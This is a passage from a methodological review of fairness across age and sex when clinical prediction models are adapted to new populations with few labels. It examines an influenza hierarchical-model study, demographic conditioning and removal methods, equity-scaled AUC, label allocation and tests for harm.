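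| Hutterite colonies | 787 of 1,281 (61%) | Members of farming colonies in Canada, sampled by nurses |

If people of the same age and sex had the same chance of testing positive in every study, each study's share of positive tests would be a weighted average of the same ten subgroup rates. To produce the observed shares, at least one subgroup would need a rate of 30% or less and another 62% or more, and the studies would need very different mixes of people. But the largest age band was 16 to 44 in both GoViral, where 56% of tests were positive, and Hong Kong, where 30% were.

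British surveillance data suggest that age differences are too small to explain the 32-percentage-point difference between FluWatch and Hong Kong. In *Effectiveness of seasonal influenza vaccine for adults and children*, which covers patients swabbed in primary care in 2015–16, the share testing positive was lowest at 65 and over (15%) and highest at 18 to 44 (34%). In *Using Point of Care Testing to estimate influenza vaccine effectiveness*, with 648 swabs, it ranged from 14% to 24% by age and was 18% in women and 23% in men. At the 2015–16 rates, even a study of only 18-to-44-year-olds and one of only people 65 and over would differ by just 19 percentage points. The comparison is rough because influenza affects ages differently from season to season, but a difference between seasons would itself break the assumption.

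Enrolment is a more likely explanation. GoViral asked volunteers for specimens when they had cold or flu-like symptoms, according to Goff, Rowe and colleagues (2015), in *Surveillance of Acute Respiratory Infections Using Community-Submitted Symptoms and Specimens*. *Symptom profiles of community cases infected by influenza, RSV, rhinovirus, seasonal coronavirus* describes how FluWatch asked for a swab on the second day of any cough, cold, sore throat or flu-like illness. *Hand Hygiene Practices and the Risk of Human Coronavirus Infections* reports that in its first winter FluWatch asked for swabs only while influenza was circulating, which would have raised the positive share further. In Hong Kong, health workers swabbed household members over several weeks. The 4,954 observations come from the households of 99 patients, about 50 per household, so many must be repeat swabs, probably including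 some from people who weren't ill.

For example, suppose 10% of women aged 16 to 44 are infected, and 80% of infected women and 20% of the others have symptoms. A study that tests everybody finds 10% positive, while one that tests only women with symptoms finds 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, even though the women's infection risk is the same in both. The causal diagram can't represent this difference because it lets age and sex, but not symptoms, affect who enters a study.

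The outcome may also differ across the studies. The 2018 paper describes the positives in three of them as influenza but describes those in GoViral only as "positive laboratory results", which could include other viruses.

If the method followed Bayes' rule exactly, a wrong assumption about infection risk would mainly harm calibration, and γ₀ could absorb some of the error. But the method measures a symptom by the share of people with it who test positive, and that share depends on how common infection is. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of cases and 20% of non-cases, and cough in 80% of cases and 60% of non-cases.

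| Share of people infected | Positive among those with fever | Positive among those with a cough |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 36% |
| 60% | 86% | 67% |

Fever looks 1.7 times as informative as cough in the first population and 1.3 times in the second, even though the illness is the same. An error in the infection rate can therefore change the ranking within a subgroup too.

A team can test the assumption before using the hierarchy. It would multiply each subgroup's positive rate in the source by that subgroup's share of the target, add up the results, and compare the total with the target's observed rate. With 104 randomly chosen labels and a rate near 56%, the observed rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to detect differences this large.

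### A simpler hierarchy

If the check fails, feature duplication offers a way to keep the sharing without assuming equal risk. Besides a general copy and a target copy of each symptom, the team adds one copy for each age band and each sex. The effect of fever for an older woman in the target is then the sum of four coefficients, for example

0.9 (general) − 0.4 (65 and over) + 0.1 (women) + 0.2 (target) = 0.8.

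The usual penalty keeps the last three near zero unless the data support them. Baseline terms for age, sex and the target let infection rates differ. Larger studies automatically count for more because the model learns from individual patients. The version that lost AUC in 2020 instead placed age and sex in the same list as the symptoms. The simpler hierarchy is untested on the influenza data, and with only 20 labels the penalty will leave it close to the pooled model.

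### Conditioning an image model on age and sex

HyperAdapt, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, applies a similar idea to medical images. A large network trained on everybody stays fixed. A second, small network takes the patient's age and sex and produces adjustments to the large network's weights:

weights for this patient = shared weights + adjustment.

Age can enter as a number, so people aged 64 and 65 get almost the same model, whereas age bands would put them in different groups.

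A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, too many to adjust freely using two facts about a patient. HyperAdapt builds the adjustment by multiplying a 1,000 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 1,000 matrix, which takes only 8,000 numbers. Layers of the same size also share part of the calculation. On skin photographs, with skin type as the patient attribute, this restricted version reached an F1 score of 0.538 with 2.5 million parameters. A version that adjusted every weight freely needed 184 million parameters and scored 0.492, below the unadapted model's 0.502.

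The most relevant results come from ODIR-5k, a collection of eye photographs from 5,000 patients, because age and sex (which the paper calls "gender") were its only attributes. With one type of network, the F1 score rose from 0.576 to 0.613, compared with 0.586 for separate models. The equalized-odds gap fell by about a fifth relative to the unadapted model. Accuracy was 0.669, slightly below 0.672 for separate models. Larger gains on another set of skin photographs can't be attributed to age and sex, because the model was also given facts such as the lesion's diameter and whether it bled.

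Xu and colleagues trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on 20% of the same dataset. The results therefore don't show whether the adjustments would work in a new population, or whether a clinic could learn them from 100 labels.

### Reinforcing or suppressing age and sex

Raumanns and colleagues trained three versions of a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The *base* model did only that. The *reinforcing* model also learned to predict the patient's sex or age from the image. The *adversarial* model learned to make sex or age hard to predict. The researchers took images from an international archive and built training sets with seven mixes of women and men and three mixes of ages. They trained each version five times on each mix, for a total of 150 training runs.

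All three models performed similarly overall, and neither addition reliably closed the gap between the sexes. When the training set was all or nearly all male, all three did better for men. When women made up half or more of a mixed training set, the base model already performed about equally well for both sexes.

The clearest improvement over the base model was on the women-only set. Every patient in that set is a woman, so a network can't learn to predict or hide sex from it, and the improvement must have another cause. The adversarial model may have improved because the researchers wrote it in different software. The reinforcing model also predicted sex poorly, with an AUC of 0.73 at best.

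AUC generally fell with patient age, whichever ages dominated the training data. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of disease in older skin. But their training set of mostly older patients had only 2,348 images, compared with 4,740 in the set of mostly younger patients, so the comparison may understate how much older patients would gain from better representation.

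Unlike Xu and colleagues, they also tested their models on new populations without further training, using 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and 1,011 magnified images from Italy. AUC dropped in both, and more in Brazil, where the type of camera had also changed. Patients aged 50 or under still had the highest AUC in Brazil, while the Italian data had no ages. The pattern by sex did not carry over. Adversarial models trained mostly on women now did better for women than for men, which they had not done on the original images. The study reports no significance tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

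### Removing demographic information

A model with no information about sex can't use sex as a shortcut, but it also loses whatever sex indicates about the disease. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, distinguish two ways to remove this information. *Marginal* removal makes the model's internal features look the same for women and men overall, while *class-conditional* removal does this separately among cases and among non-cases.

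Marginal removal leads to demographic parity, so the model flags the same share of each group. If 10% of younger and 30% of older patients have the outcome and the model flags 20% of each group, it must misclassify at least 10% of each. Changing the share flagged doesn't help, because the two error rates always add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between the outcome rates. Class-conditional removal leads to equalized odds, which doesn't force these errors.

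Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They first removed half the positive examples from the group with the lower outcome rate (from women, in the X-ray data). The table shows two of the seven tasks, with women and men as the groups. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far average predicted risk is from the observed rate.

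| Task | Training | AUC | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level occupation, Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Marginal removal | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| | Class-conditional removal | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Fluid in the lungs, chest X-rays | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Marginal removal | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Class-conditional removal | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

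In the census data, marginal removal created a large new bias. On X-rays it halved the equalized-odds gap with almost no loss of AUC, a better result than the paper's general conclusion suggests. But calibration got much worse, so the same predicted risk corresponded to different actual risks for women and men. Removal was also incomplete, since a separate classifier could still predict sex from the X-ray features with an AUC of about 0.62, down from 0.98.

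Class-conditional removal seems better, but it needs cases and non-cases in every group. In the one tabular dataset where part of a group had fewer than 80 records, the method widened the equalized-odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28. It can also hide real differences between groups. If older patients with a disease tend to have milder forms, forcing their features to match those of younger patients makes mild disease in one group look like severe disease in the other.

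Parikh and colleagues simulated changes in outcome rates within each dataset but did not test a new population. As the rates changed, the equalized-odds gap stayed small with class-conditional removal, but marginal removal no longer achieved demographic parity.

A model can contain a lot of demographic information without large performance gaps between groups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained different *adapters* for a fixed, pretrained X-ray network. Adapters are small models that turn the network's features into diagnoses. They trained on 332,249 images and tested on 33,394 from the same database, measuring AUC for eight findings by race, sex and camera view.

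The most complex adapter had the highest AUC for all eight findings. For pneumonia, AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.791 without an adapter. This adapter also held the most information about race, with an AUC of 0.946 for identifying Black patients, compared with 0.893. Yet the gaps between groups grew for some findings and shrank for others. An adapter built only on the network's early layers held the least information about race (AUC 0.880 for Black patients) but had some of the largest gaps.

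This study provides better evidence about race than about sex. Every version of the model identified sex almost perfectly, with AUCs from 0.987 to 0.999, so the study could show little about whether the performance gaps vary with how well a model identifies sex. It reported no results by age and did not test a new population.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that X-ray models containing less demographic information tended to have smaller fairness gaps on outside data. However, Yang and colleagues were choosing among thousands of finished models, and those with less demographic information may have relied less on shortcuts in general. Removing the information from a single model is a different intervention, and none of the 2026 studies tested it while adapting a model to a new population with few labels.

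## Comparing adaptation methods for fairness across age and sex

A team that has adapted a model in several ways has to pick one version, usually with few labels left for comparing them. It should write down the subgroups, baseline and summary measure before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards would let it find a combination that favours almost any method.

### Choosing subgroups and a minimum number of cases

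Many fairness studies leave out age. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 healthcare AI studies from 2020 to 2024 that assessed fairness between groups. Of these, 67% compared patients by sex and 64% by race or ethnicity, but only 36% by age. Yet the age gap was larger than the sex gap in all four moved models compared earlier. The review searched one database for papers containing the phrase "bias mitigation", so it probably missed studies that measured gaps without trying to reduce them. It also counted each attribute separately, so it doesn't show how many studies looked at combinations such as women over 65.

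Only 14% of the studies used clinical groups, such as patients with a particular disease, and 5% used institutional ones, such as the make of scanner. Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals and identified eleven groups at risk of unfair treatment, mostly clinical and socioeconomic. A team planning a comparison by age and sex could ask its own clinicians which groups are at risk before deciding which to include.

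The plan should also state the minimum number of cases and non-cases the team needs to report an AUC. With 20 of each, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.14, so only a serious failure would be detectable. For a subgroup below the minimum, the team can report the counts alone or use a rule written in advance to merge the subgroup with a neighbouring age band.

### Dividing 100 labels among ten subgroups

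Target labels can be used to adapt the model, tune it (choose settings such as the weight on target patients) or test it. Each patient should be used for only one of these, because a method tuned on the test patients will look better than it is.

Suppose a clinic can label 100 patients. Of all its patients, 10% have the outcome, and they fall into five age bands, each with equal numbers of women and men. The clinic can choose whom to label at random, or it can *stratify*, which here means picking ten patients at random from each of the ten age-sex subgroups.

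| Subgroup's share of patients | Expected labels, random | Chance of at least one case, random | Labels, stratified | Chance of at least one case, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 18% | 10 | 65% |
| 5% | 5 | 39% | 10 | 65% |
| 8% | 8 | 55% | 10 | 65% |
| 15% | 15 | 78% | 10 | 65% |
| 20% | 20 | 87% | 10 | 65% |

Each row describes two subgroups, one of women and one of men. On average, 5.5 of the ten subgroups get at least one case with random labelling, and 6.5 do with stratified labelling. Stratifying helps the smallest subgroups most and leaves the largest worse off. It also makes overall figures less precise, because the clinic has to weight patients back to their true shares. An overall average estimated from 100 stratified labels is about as precise as one from 70 random labels.

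Stratified labelling is the better choice for learning about small subgroups, but neither plan yields enough cases to compare all ten, since each yields only about ten in total. If the clinic keeps half the stratified labels for testing, each subgroup has five test labels, with a 41% chance that they include at least one case. With so few, it makes more sense to fix the settings in advance instead of tuning them, and to test only broad groups such as the two sexes.

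A team can compare the methods in detail by rehearsing on a population that already has plenty of labels, such as one of several source hospitals, and treating it as the target. The team leaves that hospital out of the source data, gives each method 100 of the hospital's labels, and tests on the remaining patients. At a 10% outcome rate, about 2,000 test patients spread evenly over ten subgroups would provide 20 cases in each. The rehearsal is informative only to the extent that its shift resembles the real one, so the team still needs the clinic's own labels to check for an obvious failure.

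### Three baselines

Each baseline isolates one possible source of improvement.

| Compare the adapted model with | To find out whether |
|---|---|
| The unadapted source model | Adapting helps at all |
| The target-only model | The source data help |
| The same method without age and sex | Age and sex help |

Every version should get the same labels and the same amount of tuning. The last baseline matters most for demographic-aware adaptation, as a study of eye images shows. In *FairDomain*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect glaucoma on one type of retinal image and moved them to another. Both types came from the same 10,000 patients, so the patient mix couldn't explain any change. The researchers then added a module that uses a patient's demographic group to decide which image features should count for more. These are the AUCs by sex (the paper says "gender").

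| Model | Overall | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, original image type | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.806 |
| Unadapted, new image type | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.536 |
| CDTrans | 0.633 | 0.631 | 0.634 |
| CDTrans with the demographic module | 0.635 | 0.633 | 0.636 |
| IRM | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.671 |
| IRM with the demographic module | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.678 |

CDTrans adapts a model using unlabelled target images, while IRM uses only source images and is designed to learn features that also work on other data. CDTrans alone raised AUC by 0.096 over the unadapted model, and adding the demographic module increased the gain to 0.098. Tian and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and a difference of only 0.002 could easily be chance. They also report no model trained on labelled target images, which would have shown how much of the lost AUC could be recovered.

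The study reports that disparities between groups generally got worse after the move, but the gaps in AUC shrank. The gap between the sexes fell from 0.010 to 0.002, and the gaps by race and ethnicity roughly halved, because the model had become nearly useless for everyone. The dataset included patients' ages, but the study gives no results by age.

### Repeated draws and shared test patients

A clinic labels only one set of 100 patients, and a different set might have made another method look best. In a rehearsal, the team can repeat the comparison with, say, 200 random draws of labels, giving every method the same draw each time. It should report each method's average AUC in each subgroup and how often the method did worse than its baseline. Two methods might both raise AUC for older men by 0.02 on average, although one lowers it in 5% of draws and the other in 40%. The first is safer because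 the clinic can't choose its draw.

More draws do not add test patients, so if all 200 models are tested on the same seven older men with the disease, the average is precise for those seven men but weak evidence about others. The team therefore also needs an interval that reflects the choice of test patients, for instance from bootstrap resampling.

In *MultiFair*, Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained every model six times and ran paired significance tests, which is more than most studies did. Their method combines several kinds of data, such as eye scans and clinical notes, and adjusts training to help groups with a low AUC. It does not involve a move to a new population. The two eye datasets have standard training and test splits, so the spread over six runs mostly reflects randomness in training and leaves out the uncertainty due to which patients were in the test set.

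All methods should be tested on the same patients, because a patient who is hard to rank usually lowers every method's AUC. With 20 cases and 20 non-cases, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.071. If two methods are tested on separate groups of this size, the difference between their AUCs has a standard error of 0.10. If they are tested on the same group and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is

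√(0.071² + 0.071² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.071²) = 0.032.

A paired bootstrap, which records the difference between the two AUCs on each resample, takes this into account automatically.

### Summaries of subgroup AUC

With ten subgroups and five methods, a comparison produces 50 AUCs, and researchers usually reduce them to one figure per method. Besides the AUC gap, they can use the lowest subgroup AUC or the plain average over subgroups. Tian and colleagues and Zubair and colleagues use *equity-scaled AUC*:

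equity-scaled AUC = overall AUC ÷ (1 + sum over subgroups of |overall AUC − subgroup AUC|).

It equals the overall AUC when every subgroup has that same AUC, and it falls as subgroup AUCs move further above or below the overall AUC.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Subgroup AUCs | 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.74 and 0.74 |
| AUC gap | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lowest subgroup AUC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
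| Average over subgroups | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Equity-scaled AUC | 0.80 ÷ 1.10 = 0.727 | 0.74 ÷ 1 = 0.740 |

Equity-scaled AUC favours B, although A ranks patients better in both subgroups. Choosing B would be levelling down.

People who use equity-scaled AUC can reasonably reply that a fairness measure has to include overall performance, because uniformly poor performance also produces a small gap. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *FairLLaVA*, a study of models that write reports on medical images, and Zubair and colleagues' results support it. On one glaucoma dataset, a simple image model had AUCs of 0.760 for men and 0.757 for women, while MultiFair had 0.881 and 0.844. The simple model had the smaller gap but performed much worse for both sexes. Equity-scaled AUC correctly ranks MultiFair higher, by 0.830 to 0.755. Users of the measure could also argue that equality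 is worth some loss of accuracy, for example when groups compete for a limited number of follow-up tests.

Someone should decide how much overall AUC can be lost in exchange for a smaller gap between subgroups, but the formula already sets that trade-off, and not on the basis of clinical reasoning. At an overall AUC of 0.80, a gap of 0.10 between two subgroups lowers the score as much as losing 0.073 of overall AUC.

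Equity-scaled AUC has two further problems when the subgroups are age bands. First, overall AUC can differ from every subgroup AUC, as it does for the age-only model described at the start (0.74 overall, 0.50 in both age groups). That model has no AUC gap between age groups, but its equity-scaled AUC is only 0.50. Second, the sum of the differences between overall and subgroup AUC grows with the number of subgroups, even if the differences are due to chance. If a model has a true AUC of 0.80 everywhere and each subgroup has 5 cases and 20 non-cases, subgroup AUCs would differ from the overall AUC by about 0.10 on average. Across ten subgroups, these differences add up to about 1, which cuts equity-scaled AUC to 0.40. Two results are therefore comparable only if they use the same subgroups and the same test patients. Bhosale and colleagues replace the sum with the gap between the best and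 worst groups, which depends less on the number of subgroups but still ranks B above A.

The lowest subgroup AUC and the average AUC can also mislead. Among ten small subgroups, which one has the lowest AUC often depends on chance, and that AUC may stay low under every method because those patients are hard to rank. The average can rise even when the AUC for one subgroup falls. A team should report the AUC for every subgroup in a table and use any summary only as an aid to reading it.

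A comparison of adaptation methods should report errors at the threshold the clinic will use as well as AUC, since the two can favour different methods. Zubair and colleagues compared their method, MultiFair, with an earlier fairness method, FairVision, across racial groups. MultiFair had the higher AUC, 0.863 to 0.797, but at a threshold of 0.5 its equalized-odds gap was 14.5 percentage points and FairVision's was 7.0. They explain that MultiFair is designed to improve ranking, which AUC measures. They also trained separate models for the comparisons by gender and by race, so the results don't show that one model can do well on both. A clinic that will use a single model needs both its age and sex results to come from that model.

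### The test for harm

Patients who give a model their age and sex can reasonably expect that doing so won't make their predictions worse. The test for harm checks this by comparing each subgroup's results under the model that uses age and sex with its results under the same model trained without them. The test doesn't require equal performance across subgroups, so it doesn't penalise a model because some patients are harder to rank. A model fails if it narrows the gap between subgroups by making results for the better-performing ones worse than they were without age and sex.

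The idea of fairness without harm comes from work on group preferences. According to *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), Ustun, Liu and Parkes proposed in 2019 using a decision tree to split people by several attributes and find the division that best achieves it. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) turned the principle into two checks. *Rationality* means that no group would get better predictions from a model that ignores group attributes, and *envy-freeness* means that no group would get better predictions by reporting a different age or sex. To check envy-freeness, a team can change those inputs and score the patients again, without training another model.

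Their main example is a model that screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30–60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30–60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
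| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding age and sex reduced the overall error but increased it for men under 30 and women over 60. These are errors on the training data, though Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same pattern on test data. The groups are small, and an increase of 2.8 percentage points among 49 men means one or two more errors.

An invented example from the research literature shows how adding age and sex to a model can harm one group. All 25 young men and all 25 older women are ill, while all 24 young women and all 27 older men are healthy. A model without age and sex calls everyone healthy and makes 50 errors. A model that adds one amount for being young and another for being female can't represent this pattern. At best it makes 24 errors, all among the young women, for whom the simpler model made none. A separate term for each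 combination of age and sex would remove the problem.

Terms of this kind shift the scores of everyone in a subgroup equally, so they affect error rates much more than AUC within the subgroup. Results from five clinical datasets with age and sex groups fit this. The table gives the largest loss and largest gain in AUC for any group, compared with a logistic regression that ignored age and sex. Where no group lost AUC, the smallest gain replaces the largest loss.

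| Dataset | Patients | Age and sex as inputs | Separate model for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | −0.036 to +0.008 | −0.190 to +0.039 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | −0.001 to +0.002 | −0.005 to +0.119 |
| Cardiac, eICU | 1,341 | −0.001 to +0.002 | −0.104 to +0.096 |
| Cardiac, MIMIC | 5,289 | 0.000 to +0.001 | +0.006 to +0.053 |
| Mortality | 25,366 | −0.001 to +0.004 | +0.011 to +0.114 |

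Separate models raised AUC for every group in the two largest datasets and lowered it for at least one group in the three smallest. A shortage of labels would produce this pattern, although the largest loss comes from a test set of only about 36 people split across four groups. The sizes of these changes are more useful than the study's counts of significant harms, because the counts include an AUC violation for every group in the two largest datasets, where separate models raised AUC. The printed null hypothesis also has the opposite sign from its description in words.

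In FairDomain, adding the demographic module to IRM raised equity-scaled AUC from 0.667 to 0.670, but AUC for women fell from 0.678 to 0.670. The fall may be due to chance, but it is a possible harm that readers would miss if they saw only the equity-scaled AUC.

If a group does worse with a model that uses age and sex, the simplest remedy is to use the model without them for that group. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest choosing the best available model for each group. The team should make that choice on tuning data, not test data. It should then check calibration, since the same score from two models may correspond to different risks when a doctor compares a woman with a man.

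### When the test for harm can't decide

A non-significant loss doesn't show that a subgroup is safe. The team should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say 0.05 of AUC, and look at the interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies below zero, the data show harm. If it lies entirely above −0.05, the data rule out a loss that matters. Otherwise the result is undecided. With 20 cases and 20 non-cases and the correlation assumed earlier, the interval is about ±0.06, so even an observed difference of zero would leave the result undecided. With 100 cases and 400 non-cases, it is about ±0.025, so an observed difference of zero would rule out a loss of 0.05.

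Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, prove that some datasets are too small for any test to show reliably whether adding personal attributes reduces the error rate by a given amount in every group. They measure a test's reliability by averaging its rates of false alarms and missed benefits. With 100 patients, one yes-or-no attribute and a target reduction of 1 percentage point, no test can guarantee an average below 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

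Their formula for the minimum group size assumes the worst case, in which one model is right and the other is wrong for every patient. Two versions of the same model usually agree much more often. The last column below applies their general result to models that differ in this way on one patient in ten. Both columns assume eight groups of equal size, such as four age bands in each sex, and a tolerated average of 25%.

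| Gain in every group | Patients per group, worst case | Patients per group, models differ on one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| 5 percentage points | 880 | 89 |
| 10 percentage points | 221 | 23 |

A reliable test is impossible below these sizes and may need more. They apply to error rates rather than AUC, but a clinic with 100 labels still can't confirm a small benefit in each of ten subgroups. Cornelis and colleagues had the same problem with a model that predicts long stays in intensive care. Adding age and race reduced overall error by 0.26 percentage points but increased it by 2.16 points among 696 younger non-white patients. They had chosen 0.2 points as a worthwhile gain, but the data could not support a reliable test for a gain of that size.

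When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model should use age and sex, the default should depend on the drawbacks of including them. Suriyakumar and colleagues advise against asking for sensitive information without evidence that it helps. Clinics already record age and sex, so the stronger reason to leave them out is that the simpler model has fewer ways to fail in a subgroup nobody can test.

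### What to publish

Two current guidelines, TRIPOD+AI for prediction models and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, cover most of what readers need. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) explains the TRIPOD+AI items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes the 18 new or modified items in STARD-AI, which include dataset practices and algorithmic bias. The numbers below refer to TRIPOD+AI. The last two entries go beyond it because it has no specific item on repeated draws of labels or the test for harm.

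- The protocol, with the subgroups, the minimum number of cases and the main measure, and any departures from it (18c).
- Differences between the source and target populations in setting, eligibility, features and outcome (16, 20c).
- How the team chose patients to label and divided them between adaptation, tuning and testing, with confirmation that nobody appears in more than one part (12a).
- The number of patients and cases in each part (21), broken down by subgroup.
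- Every baseline, and the criteria for calling one method better than another (12e).
- The adaptation method, including any changes made for particular groups, and the performance of the adapted model (12f, 24).
- AUC and calibration for each subgroup, with confidence intervals (23a), and "undefined" where a subgroup has only one class.
- The number of label draws, and how much each subgroup's AUC varied between them.
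- The difference between the models with and without age and sex in each subgroup, with its interval, including the undecided results.

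## What the influenza study's subgroup results show

The 2020 influenza study by Mhasawade and colleagues is one of the few that use age and sex to adapt a model to a new population with few labels and then report AUC for every combination of age and sex. Its main result is that a hierarchical model, which shares parameters between people of the same age or sex, had the highest AUC on all four datasets. The subgroup results support a narrower claim, and some of them look wrong.

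### Four datasets and six methods

Each of the four influenza studies was the target population once, with the other three as sources. Every record lists the same four symptoms. Each dataset has ten subgroups, for 40 in all. In the main comparison, the methods had 20% of the target's labels.

| Target | Observations | Positive tests | Labels at 20% | Largest age band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoViral | 520 | 291 | 104 | 16–44 |
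| FluWatch | 915 | 567 | 183 | 45–64 |
| Hong Kong | 4,954 | 1,471 | 991 | 16–44 |
| Hutterite colonies | 1,281 | 787 | 256 | 5–15 |

These samples are small but have a high proportion of cases. A random fifth of GoViral would include about 58 positive tests, and a clinic where 10% of patients have the outcome would need about 580 labels to find that many. The results therefore provide little evidence about a clinic with 104 labels and ten cases.

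The six methods differ in whether they use source data and whether they use age and sex.

| Method | Source data | Age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only model | No | No |
| Pooled logistic regression | Yes | No |
| Duplicated features | Yes | No |
| Duplicated features with age and sex | Yes | Yes |
| Hierarchy | Yes | No |
| Hierarchy with age and sex | Yes | Yes |

These comparisons are good for showing whether the source data help and whether age and sex help. They don't include a source model without adaptation, so they can't show how much the move to a new population lowered AUC.

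### Overall AUC

| Method | GoViral | FluWatch | Hong Kong | Hutterite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only model | 0.594 | 0.584 | 0.865 | 0.712 |
| Pooled logistic regression | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.914 | 0.724 |
| Duplicated features | 0.588 | 0.521 | 0.806 | 0.732 |
| Hierarchy with age and sex | 0.744 | 0.754 | 0.919 | 0.814 |

The hierarchy with age and sex beat the target-only model by 0.054 to 0.170. In the Hutterite data, the hierarchy without age and sex reached only 0.680, so the demographic information seems to have mattered there.

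Adding age and sex had the opposite effect on duplicated features, lowering their AUC on all four datasets, and no other method did worse on any of them. Mhasawade and colleagues nevertheless write that methods using population attributes performed best and that the target-only model and pooled regression performed worst. Their figures don't support this. Even without age and sex, duplicated features did worse than the target-only model on three of the four datasets.

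The 2018 version of the work, which used the same datasets, suggests how much such figures can change. In it, Mhasawade and colleagues compared their two best methods, the hierarchy and duplicated features, at four proportions of target labels. Both methods used age and sex. The table gives the hierarchy's AUC minus that of duplicated features.

| Share of target labels | GoViral | FluWatch | Hong Kong | Hutterite |
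|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.001 | −0.148 | +0.015 | +0.043 |
| 15% | +0.030 | −0.019 | +0.013 | +0.007 |
| 20% | +0.017 | +0.015 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
| 25% | +0.026 | −0.047 | −0.029 | −0.079 |

The hierarchy led on all four datasets only with 20% of the labels, and the team chose 20% for its main comparison after seeing how AUC varied with the share of labels. They conclude that the hierarchy is most useful below 25%, and it led in 10 of the 12 comparisons at 20% or less. But leads of 0.003 and 0.004 are meaningless when the AUCs vary this much. On FluWatch, duplicated features scored 0.718 with 15% of the labels, 0.612 with 20% and 0.757 with 25%. Adding labels shouldn't make a model so much worse and then better again, so most of the swing probably comes from which people ended up in the training set. Neither version of the work gives a confidence interval for any AUC.

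The baselines also changed between the two versions. At 20% of the labels, pooled regression had an AUC of 0.681 on GoViral in 2018 and 0.500 in 2020, while the hierarchy's AUC on FluWatch rose from 0.627 to 0.754. If duplicated features with age and sex had kept their 2018 AUCs, the 2020 hierarchy's AUC would be higher by 0.142 on FluWatch, 0.051 on GoViral and 0.005 on the Hong Kong data, and lower by 0.010 on the Hutterite data. That would still be a respectable result, though the two methods would be nearly equal on the Hong Kong and Hutterite data.

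### Overall figures that match a plain average

Because overall AUC also counts pairs of people from different subgroups, it should almost never equal the plain average of the subgroup AUCs. For the hierarchy on GoViral, the six subgroup AUCs give

(0.842 + 0.910 + 0.807 + 0.666 + 0.500 + 0.741) ÷ 6 = 0.744,

which is exactly the overall figure. The Hong Kong and Hutterite figures for the hierarchy also match their plain averages to within 0.001. So do the target-only figures for GoViral and FluWatch and the duplicated-features figure for Hong Kong. This many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. (The hierarchy's FluWatch figure doesn't fit. Its subgroup AUCs average about 0.8, and the overall figure is 0.754. The team may have calculated overall AUC in more than one way.)

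If the overall figures are unweighted averages across subgroups, a subgroup of ten people counts as much as one of several hundred. On GoViral, the hierarchy leads the target-only model by 0.150. Men aged 65 and over would account for 0.044 of that, because their AUC rose from 0.238 to 0.500. In Hong Kong, girls under 5, whose AUC also rose to 0.500, would account for 0.038 of the 0.113 lead over duplicated features. In both subgroups, the hierarchy only matches the AUC of a model that gives everyone the same score.

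### The subgroup results

Six of the 40 subgroups have no AUC. Two of these cover ages 5 to 15 in GoViral, which had no participants in that age range, and the other four cover children under 5.

In the remaining 34, the hierarchy with age and sex beat the target-only model at least 28 times. This is the best evidence for the hierarchy, stronger than the overall figures, because no single small subgroup can produce it. However, the wins are not independent, because all the subgroups in a dataset share one draw of labels.

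The improvement looks largest in FluWatch, where AUCs ranged from 0.105 to 0.719 with duplicated features and from 0.747 to 0.928 with the hierarchy. For men aged 45 to 64, the target-only model scored 0.293 and the hierarchy 0.757. The hierarchy scored lower than the target-only model for boys aged 5 to 15 (0.747 against 0.762) and men aged 16 to 44 (0.787 against 0.808), so the source data brought these groups no visible benefit. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

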